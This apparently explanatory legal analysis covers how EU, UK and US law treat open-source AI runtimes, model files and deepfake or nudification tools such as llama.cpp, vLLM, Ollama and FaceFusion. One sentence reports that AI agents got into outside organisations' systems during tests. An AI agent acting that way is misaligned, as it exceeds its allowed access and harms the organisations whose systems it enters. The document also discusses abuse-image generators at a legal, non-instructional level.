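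FaceFusion's maintainers could argue that swapping a classmate's face into a pornographic video falls outside the ban. Under Article 5(1b), altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of anyone's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual acts shown, and the swap does neither.

That argument would probably fail, because the swap generates a realistic video of an identifiable person who wasn't in the original. The regulation's examples of harmless changes are edits such as a new background or better contrast, and under the regulation a depiction can be realistic without fully matching the person's appearance. Still, the wording is unfortunate in a law aimed at this kind of abuse.

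Guidance may help with both questions. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out. Maintainers therefore have to comply now, before the Commission has finished its guidance.

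The ban applies only to AI systems, which leaves out some of the worst material. The custom models that IWF analysts found on a dark-web forum were files of weights, which aren't a system until someone loads them into one. Their makers may well be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act's ban doesn't fit them well. Most text engines also fall outside the ban, because they don't make images, video or audio.

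The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so one with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. Some countries may not be ready to impose fines. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

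### The duty to mark output

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark the text, images, audio and video they generate in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise the output as artificial. The mark might be a pattern hidden in an image's pixels or a signed record attached to the file. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones.

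Providers don't have to mark output if the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. This exemption would cover correcting a photograph's brightness, but not swapping a face. Otherwise, providers must mark output even when the user is a private individual. In the European Commission's example, someone who makes deepfakes for a personal Christmas card doesn't have to label the card, but the provider of the software still has to mark the images.

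Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice that calls for several layers of marking and that the Commission has confirmed as adequate, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Providers that fail to mark output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

None of this binds the maintainers of a free component. The Commission only encourages them to build in support for marking where that is feasible and proportionate. Such support would be useful because one implementation in llama.cpp could serve many of the applications built on it, although the code would be easy to remove.

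### The five projects and a paid endpoint

The table gives the most likely result for each of the five projects and for a company that charges customers to use open-weight models on its servers.

| Case | Most likely category | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's engine | Component | None |
| vLLM | Component | None |
| Ollama's desktop program | AI system | Mark output, and tell users they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious |
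| bartowski's files | Component, as a copy of somebody else's model | None |
| FaceFusion | AI system | Mark output, and have adequate safeguards against intimate images |
| Paid hosted endpoint | AI system, at least if it includes a chat interface | The same as Ollama, plus safeguards against intimate images if it generates images, video or audio |

Because a user only has to type a model's name for Ollama to download and run it, treating the result as Ollama's system seems more realistic than treating the user as its builder. Ollama could dispute this classification on the grounds that its installer contains no weights, so a user who never downloads a model has no working AI system. That argument is stronger when the user imports a model from somewhere else.

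llama.cpp is moving in the same direction. Someone who copies the engine's code into their own product is using a component. Someone who uses the project's installer and suggested models is getting something much closer to Ollama. The same repository could therefore contain both a component and most of an AI system, and the maintainers would have different duties for each.

vLLM's position is simpler because somebody else normally builds the service. A company that uses vLLM to run a customer chatbot under its own name is the provider of that chatbot, and has to mark its text. It can't pass this duty back to vLLM's maintainers, though it might ask them for a feature that makes compliance easier.

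FaceFusion's classification is the hardest of the five to dispute. The program does one job, with a model chosen for that job, and people can use it directly. The maintainers' best argument is that they don't supply it commercially.

The operator of the hosted endpoint can't rely on the open-source exemption because it sells access to a service. If it offers only an API to somebody else's model, it could argue that it supplies a model and its customers build the systems. That argument is plausible for a bare API but not for one with a chat page. The operator also keeps control of the system after release, unlike the maintainers of a downloadable tool. For providers that keep this control, the Act suggests ways to follow up on misuse and report it, within the limits of privacy law.

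### Is the exemption a gap?

EuroProspects, which publishes commentary on European policy, questions whether regulators can enforce the Act at all once a tool is online and belongs "to everyone and to no one". The worry is reasonable. Suppose a man uses llama.cpp to run an uncensored model on his laptop and write threats to a former partner. Llama.cpp and the model are components, and no company has supplied him with the finished system. He is using it privately, so he has no duties as a deployer. Criminal law covers the threats, but a regulator has nobody useful to pursue under the AI Act.

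Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* presents the exemptions as recognition of what open source contributes to research, innovation and economic growth. The Linux Foundation has an interest in the exemptions because it has hosted vLLM, but its case is strong where a duty depends on suppliers knowing their customers. Without the exemption, a volunteer who published a useful library could owe paperwork to every bank and hospital that adopted it. Developers would probably respond by publishing fewer free libraries or by forbidding European use in their licences.

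Others think the exemption gives open-source developers too little. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, calls the exclusion "largely formal", because developers of open models must still comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. These duties don't fall on toolmakers, but Article 2(12) similarly offers little relief to anyone who publishes a generative application. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, supported limits on sexual deepfakes but warned in April that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much. It wanted the ban to exempt providers who take adequate precautions and respond to misuse. The final text contains a similar test, but small projects still have to guess what is adequate.

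The critics are right that nobody may have a duty when a private user assembles the parts. But abolishing the exemption for components would not help the woman who receives the threats, because Article 25(4) only requires suppliers to assist providers of high-risk systems, and her case has none. It also would not help the owner of an exposed server or the victim of a memory flaw in llama-server, whose complaints are about the security of the component itself.

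## What do other EU rules on software and intermediaries add?

Two other EU laws do more than the AI Act to help the owner of an exposed server or the victim of a memory flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to make their software secure, and the new Product Liability Directive makes them liable when defective software injures someone. Both largely exempt volunteers but can apply to companies that earn money through software they give away. A third law, the Digital Services Act, shields intermediaries from liability for other people's material, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to software that runs on the user's own computer.

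### Who has to make the software secure?

The Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. It deals with attacks on the software rather than the text a model generates, so someone could still use a fully compliant runtime to produce scam emails.

The Cyber Resilience Act's full duties apply only to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, such as software sold for a price. As under the AI Act, free software can also count as commercial if its publisher uses it to sell another service or makes certain uses of personal data a condition of using it. How the publisher paid for development is irrelevant, so vLLM's sponsors don't make it commercial. Donations matter only when they are really a price. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission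 guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a project that provides security updates only to donors.

The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects national authorities to look to it. According to a summary by another law firm, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final version doesn't treat free software as commercial just because users can buy support separately. Recital 103 of the AI Act, however, counts paid technical support as monetisation. A company that sells support for a free runtime could therefore be commercial under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

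A commercial supplier is a manufacturer and has the full set of duties. A company or foundation that gives software away may instead be an "open-source software steward" if it supports the project over the long term, keeps it viable and intends it for commercial use. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that an individual can't be a steward. Hobbyists who earn nothing from a project therefore have no duties under the Act. That probably describes bartowski, and also FaceFusion's developer unless the program earns them money. People who contribute code without controlling the releases have no duties either.

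Stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, as Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) sets out. They must also cooperate with the authorities and, depending on their role, report certain security problems. Authorities can order a steward to correct its failings, but the European Commission confirms that they can't fine it. A manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover.

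The Act's two main dates still stand. Reporting began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

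Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, but they don't have to report a flaw just because they know about it. Nobody is known to have exploited the ten llama.cpp flaws, so the reporting duty would not have applied to them, however long they stayed unpatched.

### A desktop application and a server engine

Ollama is probably a manufacturer. In one example, the Commission's draft treats a free, open-source VPN as commercial because its publisher earns money through it by offering extra servers for a fee. Ollama's free program similarly lets users reach the paid Ollama Cloud. The company could reply that the free program is a separate "community version", for which it would be only a steward. That argument works better for a business with distinct free and paid editions than for one program that offers both local and paid models.

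If Ollama is a manufacturer, it has had to report exploited flaws since September. From December 2027 it must also assess the security risks of its program, ship it with secure default settings, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The same requirements apply to the cloud service where the program needs it for one of its functions.

Ollama's local-only default address should satisfy the Act's rule on secure defaults. Ollama's documentation may not satisfy another rule, which requires instructions to mention foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. Opening the port to a network is surely one of them, and the documentation doesn't warn about it. So the Act may well require this warning, whereas an American claimant would have to prove that omitting it was careless.

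Ollama might have to assess its program's compliance again if it added a feature that created risks the original assessment hadn't considered. A security fix, by contrast, doesn't normally make an updated program a new product, and the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes changes that reduce the burden of routine fixes in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

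vLLM's position is different because a non-profit foundation owns it. The Linux Foundation has announced that its legal entities will act as stewards for the projects they host and will handle the reporting, which should include vLLM. It treats the stewards' reporting duty as having begun in September 2026. The Act leaves some room for argument about this, because its early start date applies to the article on manufacturers' reporting, whereas a separate article extends that duty to stewards.

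A steward's reporting duties depend on what it does for the project. In the European Commission's draft, a foundation that handles only branding and governance doesn't have to report anything. One that runs the project's servers has to report severe incidents on them, and one that also supplies engineers has to report exploited flaws it learns about. Much of vLLM's engineering comes from companies and outside contributors, so the foundation's duty might be narrower than its announcement suggests. Reporting exploited flaws anyway would be sensible, and the Act allows voluntary reports.

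Inferact, the company that three of vLLM's lead maintainers founded, would become a manufacturer under the Act if it sold a version of vLLM for customers to install. A service running on Inferact's own machines would generally fall outside the Act, because customers wouldn't receive any software to run. The same applies to other companies that use vLLM to answer requests over the internet, although medium-sized and larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate directive.

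llama.cpp probably has a steward too, in Hugging Face, which employs the core developers and gives the engine away for others to build on. A steward that supplies engineers is in the group with the most duties. Its security policy would have to promote effective handling of vulnerabilities, and an authority could reasonably ask how that fits with closing reports of serious flaws without a fix. But it could only order improvements.

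The Act puts more pressure on companies that build llama.cpp into commercial products. From December 2027 they will have to take reasonable steps to check the free components they use, for example by reviewing update histories, searching vulnerability databases or running their own tests. If they find a flaw, they will have to tell the maintainers, fix it in their own product and, where appropriate, share the fix. A company that ships llama-server couldn't wait for the project to fix it first. This would help with flaws like the ones Tokarev and Itach reported, because the maintainers would hear from companies with a legal reason to want the bug fixed, and some of those companies would send code.

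### Who pays when a free component is defective?

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the start date one day earlier. Versions of a program that reached the market before the start date stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software.

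The new directive expressly makes software a product, which is still an open question in the United States. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. But the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A recital reproduced by Lexaris also excludes information, including the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software". Someone who publishes only source code might therefore not be supplying a product, whereas Ollama's ready-to-run installer clearly is one. Compressed weights are harder to classify because they are data in a file, like an e-book, but people use them as a working part of a program.

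Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of personal data files. If an intruder on an exposed server deleted the owner's family photographs, the owner might have a claim, but a company that lost a day's business wouldn't.

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free runtime, and a company builds it into a cooking app that costs €5 a month. The app runs a small model on the customer's phone and adds each family member's allergies to the prompt. A bug stops the runtime from clearing its key-value cache between conversations, so the model answers a woman with a peanut allergy as if she were her husband. She eats the dish it recommends, and her hospital treatment and lost wages come to €9,000.

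She can claim the full amount from the company. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Once she has presented a plausible case, the company has to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided she shows that it is likely. An app that ignores an allergy it has on file isn't as safe as people can reasonably expect, and the company is responsible for every component it chose to include. Its terms of service can't exclude this liability.

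The volunteer owes the woman nothing under the directive, because the runtime wasn't part of a commercial activity. For the same reason, the company can't use the directive to recover its money from the volunteer. The company also accepted the runtime's "as is" licence. The woman could still sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, but she would have little reason to unless the company had gone bankrupt.

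The result changes if a business supplied the runtime commercially.

| Supplier of the runtime | Whom the woman can claim from | Can the app company recover from the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, outside any commercial activity | The app company | No |
| Large software company | Either company, for the full amount | Yes, under national rules |
| Small software company whose contract waives such claims | Either company, for the full amount | No |

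This seems a fair way to share the loss. The app company chose the runtime, could have tested it with two allergy profiles, and can buy insurance with revenue from its customers. The volunteer may never have heard of the app. But the directive gives a careless volunteer no reason to improve, so preventing harm depends on the companies that use the code.

If an attacker uses a security flaw in the cooking app to injure someone, the company remains fully liable to the victim, because the directive doesn't let a third party's act reduce its liability. A product can also be defective because it lacks a security update, if the manufacturer still controls the product.

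It is less clear whether this would help someone whose face appears in a faked sexual video, because a commercial face-swapping app that makes such a video has worked as designed. But courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. If a court treated the AI Act's ban on intimate-image generators as a product safety requirement, a victim with a diagnosed psychological injury could have a strong claim. The claim would fail against FaceFusion's developer if the project is non-commercial.

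All of this depends on national governments, which must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Governments often miss such deadlines, and it is unclear how many will meet this one. In a country that misses it, the woman couldn't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they couldn't ignore clear wording to the contrary. She might instead have a claim against the government for the delay.

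### The directive that Europe withdrew

Victims whose claims fall outside product liability have to use national rules on negligence and other wrongs, which differ between countries. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some of those claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault the claimant had proved caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

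Pressure for a replacement grew in 2026 after AI agents reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In an October interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, named Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

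A revived proposal might not change much for runtime maintainers. The old one would have helped a claimant connect a proven fault to an AI system's output, but the recipient of a scam email would still have had to show that publishing a general-purpose engine was a fault. The present debate is mainly about large AI companies. A new law could still affect maintainers if it imposed strict liability on everyone who helps supply an AI system and its definitions covered them.

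### Is a local runtime legally a conduit?

The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, gives "conduit" a precise legal meaning. It protects three kinds of intermediary from liability for information their users provide, if they meet certain conditions.

| Service | Typical example | Main conditions for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | A broadband provider | It doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information |
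| Caching | A network that keeps temporary copies of web pages to speed up delivery | It doesn't change the information, and removes its copy promptly on learning that the original has gone |
| Hosting | A website that stores users' files | It doesn't know about illegal material, or removes it promptly once it does |

To qualify, a business must first provide a service, which EU law defines here as one normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at a recipient's individual request. A free service can sometimes meet this definition. In *McFadden v Sony Music* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop's free Wi-Fi could qualify because the shop used it to advertise its goods.

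A local runtime does not meet the requirement that the service be provided at a distance. When someone types a prompt into llama.cpp on a laptop, the maintainers aren't doing anything for that person. They or a hosting site may have supplied the download at a distance, but the download ended before the user wrote the prompt, and it delivered the maintainers' own software.

Even if the runtime were a service, it would fit none of the three categories, because it does much more than carry or store what the user provides. A broadband provider delivers an email as the sender wrote it, while a runtime computes a new answer to the user's question. Calling the runtime a conduit is therefore only an analogy and has no legal effect under the Act.

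The Act therefore neither protects maintainers of local software nor imposes duties on them, such as providing a way to report illegal content. Lacking the protection doesn't make them liable, because the Act only limits liability that other laws create, but they do have to defend a claim on its merits.

They also can't rely on the Act's ban on general monitoring duties, which prevents governments from making intermediaries check everything that users send or store. If the EU required local image generators to scan every output, opponents would need other grounds, such as the rights to privacy and free expression.

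Hugging Face's model hub, by contrast, is a hosting service. If somebody reports a model that reproduces the likeness of an identified abuse victim, and the report makes the illegality clear, Hugging Face has to remove the file promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. Ollama could claim the same protection for models that users upload to its site, but not for packages it prepares and publishes itself.

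Ollama Cloud and companies that run vLLM for customers provide a service at a distance. They may count as hosts for the prompts and files that customers ask them to store. The protection for hosts fits the model's answers poorly, because those come from a system the operator runs, not from the customer.

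## When is making or supplying the tool itself a crime?

In the UK, making or supplying software whose purpose is to create sexual images of children or fake intimate images of adults can be a crime even if nobody uses it. At least one of these two offences covers undressing apps, but almost certainly neither covers general-purpose runtimes. American prosecutors usually have to show that a toolmaker meant to help someone commit a crime.

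Both UK offences come from the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April. Section 72 concerns child abuse images and carries up to five years in prison. Section 99, in force since 29 June, concerns fake intimate images of adults and carries up to three years. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months under either section must also register with the police as a sex offender.

Section 72 may not be in force yet. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it "prospective" on 25 August. A minister has to set its start date by regulations, and it is unclear whether a minister has done so since.

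### What counts as a tool for abuse images?

Offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse material or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Home Office's factsheet on child abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, explains that the images were already illegal but the models were not. It mentions one web page where the IWF found links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

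Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating such images, or for "facilitating" their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use is also an offence. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so source code, model weights, a settings file and a website can qualify. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone produced an image.

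The word "facilitating" extends the offence to things that don't make images themselves. A language model fine-tuned to write prompts for abuse images would probably count. But in the ordinary sense of the word, a runtime facilitates every image it computes, lawful or not.

The phrase "made or adapted for use for" keeps a general runtime outside section 72. Parliament used the same words in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which bans carrying offensive weapons in public. Under that Act, courts treat a flick knife as made for causing injury, but not a kitchen knife, even though attackers often use kitchen knives. The 1953 Act also covers an innocent object that the person carrying it intends to use as a weapon. Section 72 has no equivalent, so a general image program doesn't become an illegal generator when an offender installs it.

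The Act contains no exemption for AI developers, although the Home Office promises in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That is true of most developers, but someone who trains an add-on to produce abuse images is developing AI too. The promise makes most sense as a reminder that the offence depends on the tool's purpose, and a court would apply the wording of the Act in any case.

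It is less clear how a court would decide what a tool is for. The maker's intention probably matters most, because English courts presume that Parliament doesn't create serious offences without requiring a guilty mind. The House of Lords applied that presumption to a sexual offence in *B v DPP* (2000). The defences in section 72 support this reading. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect, but the maker doesn't, presumably because nobody makes something for a purpose without knowing the purpose. However, a prosecutor could argue that a tool's design shows what it is for, whatever its maker claims to have intended.

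The defence for suppliers matters most to people who handle other people's models. Suppose someone runs a script that compresses every popular new image model and uploads the results, and one of the models is an abuse model with an innocent name. They compressed it to save memory, so they probably haven't "adapted" it for abuse. But they have still supplied it, and would need to prove that they had no cause to suspect anything. That may be easy on the first day, but it will be much harder after a user comments on what the model does.

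"Prove" normally means persuading the court that something is more likely than not. Judges have sometimes used the Human Rights Act to read such wording as requiring the defendant only to produce some evidence, after which the prosecution must disprove the defence. They could do that here, but a maintainer shouldn't count on it.

The offence also limits safety testing. A maintainer can't download abuse add-ons to check whether a filter blocks them without legal risk. The law provides a defence for acts done to prevent crime, but the maintainer would have to prove it. Other defences cover the security services and the regulator Ofcom. According to the factsheet, ministers can separately authorise organisations to hold such models for testing.

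### The reasonable person and "all reasonable steps"

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". The government calls these generators "nudification tools" in its overview of the Act. Merely possessing one isn't an offence. Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, explains that a purported intimate image must look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but not be entirely a real one. A tool that makes obvious cartoons therefore falls outside the section.

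Unlike section 72, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a test of purpose. The test is how making or supplying the tool would look to a reasonable person who considered all the circumstances, so the maintainer's private intentions don't settle the matter. The circumstances presumably include the tool's name, its advertising, the examples in its documentation and what the maintainers tell users who ask for help. A developer's claim that the tool is for fashion designers won't help much if every example shows clothes being removed.

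The same test protects maintainers of general-purpose tools. A reasonable person who learned that somebody had connected llama.cpp to an undressing app would still not think its maintainers supply it for making fake nudes.

Section 99 doesn't require intimate images to be the tool's main purpose. If one of a photo editor's thirty features removes clothing, the editor as a whole may not be a generator of intimate images, but that feature could be, because even a file of settings is "information in electronic form". Maintainers of a large project could therefore commit the offence by publishing one preset for making intimate images among hundreds of harmless ones.

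The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone lacked consent, but the accused has a defence if they prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Suppose an adult performer pays a developer for a program that makes fake nudes of her. The program fits the offence, but the developer should have a defence if it works only with her face and only she can log in.

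This defence applies only after the prosecution has shown that the tool was for intimate images. Leaving a filter out of a general runtime isn't an offence under section 99, so the runtime's maintainers don't need to prove that they took any steps.

For an open-source undressing tool, however, the defence may be almost impossible to use. It requires all reasonable steps, so someone who took four out of five would fail. A hosted service can check identities, compare faces and close accounts. The developer of downloadable code can add a filter, but users can delete it. A court might accept the filter because the developer could do no more, or it might decide that a reasonable developer would have kept the code private and offered only a hosted version. The EU's ban on intimate-image generators makes some allowance for users who modify software, but section 99 doesn't mention such modifications.

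In October 2026 the Home Office published ten pages of guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can't change what a court has to decide, though it may influence which cases officers pursue.

Both offences cover UK nationals and companies acting abroad, so a British maintainer can't avoid them by moving to Berlin. A foreign maintainer who publishes from outside the UK is harder to prosecute, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat a download in London as a supply in England.

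If a company commits either offence, its directors and managers are also guilty if they consented or connived. The same rule covers people who manage an "unincorporated association", which might describe some open-source projects that have no legal entity. A lead maintainer who knowingly let a colleague publish an undressing feature would be at risk, but one who missed it in a long list of changes would not have consented.

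### Whom do the internet exemptions protect?

Each section exempts internet service providers in three situations, which closely follow the Digital Services Act's categories of mere conduit, caching and hosting. A provider that stores a user's files is exempt if it didn't know they contained a generator and, once it knew, promptly removed them or blocked access.

The definition of a provider includes any service available over the internet, so it should cover GitHub and Hugging Face's model hub. But all three exemptions apply only to information that came from somebody else. If a developer uploads an undressing tool to GitHub, GitHub can rely on the exemption until it learns what the tool is, but the developer can't.

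A host also loses the exemption for files from people acting under its authority or control. Hugging Face could therefore rely on it for a stranger's model but not for one its own staff published.

Maintainers seem to have only a weak claim to the exemption when a volunteer contributes the offending code, because a maintainer who reviews the contribution, accepts it and includes it in the next release does much more than store it.

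### Four tools under the two sections

| Tool | Section 72 (children) | Section 99 (adults) |
|---|---|---|
| General runtime | Outside | Outside |
| General image interface | Outside, unless it includes a feature made for abuse images | Probably outside, depending on its presets, examples and advertising |
| Add-on trained to make abuse images | Inside, including possession | Usually outside, because the images don't appear to show adults |
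| Undressing tool | Doubtful if it was made for pictures of adults but also works on children | Inside, unless the supplier proves the defence |

An image interface lets people load a model, type a prompt and edit parts of a picture. Erasing a jacket and asking the model to fill the gap is ordinary photo editing, but the same function can remove the rest of a person's clothes. Providing that function alone shouldn't make the maintainers guilty, since a reasonable person would see the interface as an editing tool. That could change if the maintainers distributed a preset that automatically finds clothing and replaces it with skin.

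The abuse add-on is the easiest case in the table. Section 72 covers a file of weights stored on a disk even if it is never used, unlike the EU's ban.

The entry for undressing tools is doubtful because of the purpose requirement. Someone who makes such a tool for pictures of adults can easily foresee that a user will upload a picture of a child, but foreseeing a use isn't the same as making the tool for it. If the maker advertised it to school pupils for use on their classmates, a jury would have little trouble finding that it was made for pictures of children.

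FaceFusion doesn't fit neatly into any row because it doesn't undress anyone, but it can put a real person's face on a performer's body, and the result would be a purported intimate image. Under section 99, much would depend on how the maintainers present the program. If they promote it for film and satire and turn away users who ask about pornography, they probably don't commit the offence. Someone who forks the program, removes any safeguards and offers the copy for sexual deepfakes has adapted it for that use. That fork doesn't make the original maintainers guilty.

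### Other UK offences that toolmakers could commit

Section 77 of the Crime and Policing Act creates a broader offence of carrying out "relevant internet activity" to facilitate child sexual abuse. According to the factsheet, this activity can include writing code. The prosecution has to prove intention, so the offence poses little risk to a maintainer who didn't know about the abuse. Senior executives can be liable if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance (Mondaq, *Online safety regime extended*).

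Documentation can also be illegal. Possessing advice on sexually abusing children has been an offence since 2015, and the new Act extends the offence to advice on making AI-generated abuse images. The factsheet traces the problem to a guide the IWF found in March 2023, which explained how to make such images with a mainstream image model. Maintainers who find a similar guide in their project's forum would be wise to report it and remove it immediately.

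Scams and malware come under older laws, which use different mental tests.

| Law | What the supplier must know, believe or intend |
|---|---|
| Fraud Act 2006, section 7 | Knows that the article is designed or adapted for fraud, or intends someone to use it for fraud |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Intends someone to use the article for hacking, or supplies it believing that this is likely |
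| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 45 | Believes that an offence will be committed and that their own act will assist it |

In practice, the last two probably don't cover everyone whose tool has millions of users, though read literally they might. Ollama's company, for example, must realise that some of its roughly 10 million monthly users will commit a crime, and that some of those may use Ollama to do it. But the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in hacking cases to consider whether the article has widespread legitimate uses and whether someone developed it solely for crime. The Serious Crime Act also has a defence for people who acted reasonably, though the accused has to prove it. A maintainer would be in far more danger after helping a particular user who had just described a planned fraud.

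### How do American states and prosecutors reach toolmakers?

When a toolmaker is criminally liable in the United States, it is usually for helping another person commit a crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person is guilty of aiding a federal crime only if they do something that furthers it and intend to make it easier to commit. A maintainer who merely knows that some strangers will misuse a runtime doesn't have that intention.

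Congress has made it a crime to supply a few kinds of tool. For instance, federal law prohibits selling a device knowing that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. The man who sold StealthGenie, an app for spying on other people's phones, pleaded guilty under that law in 2014 and was fined $500,000. Like StealthGenie, an undressing app has one obvious use, but Congress doesn't seem to have passed a similar law for image generators.

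State law can require less than intent. In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation by giving someone the means to commit a crime while believing it probable that the recipient intends to commit one, if this helps the recipient commit a felony. The wording applies more naturally to a supplier who knows the buyer than to someone who publishes a file for anybody to download.

California's AB 621 deals with deepfake tools directly, but it allows lawsuits rather than prosecutions. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing civil liability for non-consensual digitised sexually explicit material*. People shown in sexual deepfakes can sue those who made or shared them, and anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" that conduct (LegiScan's *CA AB621*).

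The law treats a "deepfake pornography service" more harshly than other tools. The term means a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create such material, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1705*, an analysis of a later bill. This definition is narrower than section 99 because it would exclude a general photo editor with one undressing feature. The California Senate's *AB 621* says that the owner or operator of such a service counts as creating and disclosing the images, and is presumed to have known that there was no consent.

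The presumption also reaches businesses that keep the service running. If a victim or a public prosecutor sends such a business the required evidence and it carries on, the law presumes that it is helping knowingly or recklessly. This fits businesses that can withdraw their services, such as a web host, a payment company or a company that sells the site technical support for vLLM. It fits vLLM's maintainers badly, because a site that already has the software doesn't need anything further from them.

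### The Tornado Cash prosecution

The closest American test of when publishing and running code becomes a crime is the prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency "mixer" Tornado Cash, which hides where money came from. Many users pay equal amounts into a shared pool, and each later withdraws the same amount to a new address, so an observer can't match deposits with withdrawals. The pools run as programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and the founders gave up the power to alter or stop them in 2020. The mixer is "non-custodial", meaning its developers don't hold users' money. American authorities say that criminals used it to launder more than $1 billion (The Block's *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm*).

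Besides the code Storm wrote, prosecutors relied on the website through which many people used the pools, and on the founders' profits from a related digital token. They alleged that the founders knew North Korean hackers were laundering stolen money, and that they added a screening measure they knew was easy to get around. Storm's lawyers argued that he had built a privacy tool and couldn't control what strangers did with it.

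On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, as Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports. The Justice Department wants to try Storm again on both. Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027 while Storm's motion for acquittal was still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

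The department has meanwhile become more lenient towards developers. In April 2025 it told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users do. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent isn't a crime. He added that prosecutors would not bring certain new unlicensed-transmission charges against developers of truly decentralised software who don't control users' money. The Treasury had lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

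The retrial seems at odds with these statements but doesn't necessarily contradict them. CryptoSlate's *Prosecutors push to put crypto founder back in court* notes that the department is pursuing the charges on which it can argue that Storm knew about specific crimes and carried on. So prosecutors are alleging ill intent. Galeotti's assurance is also only a policy, which a later administration could drop and which doesn't bind state prosecutors.

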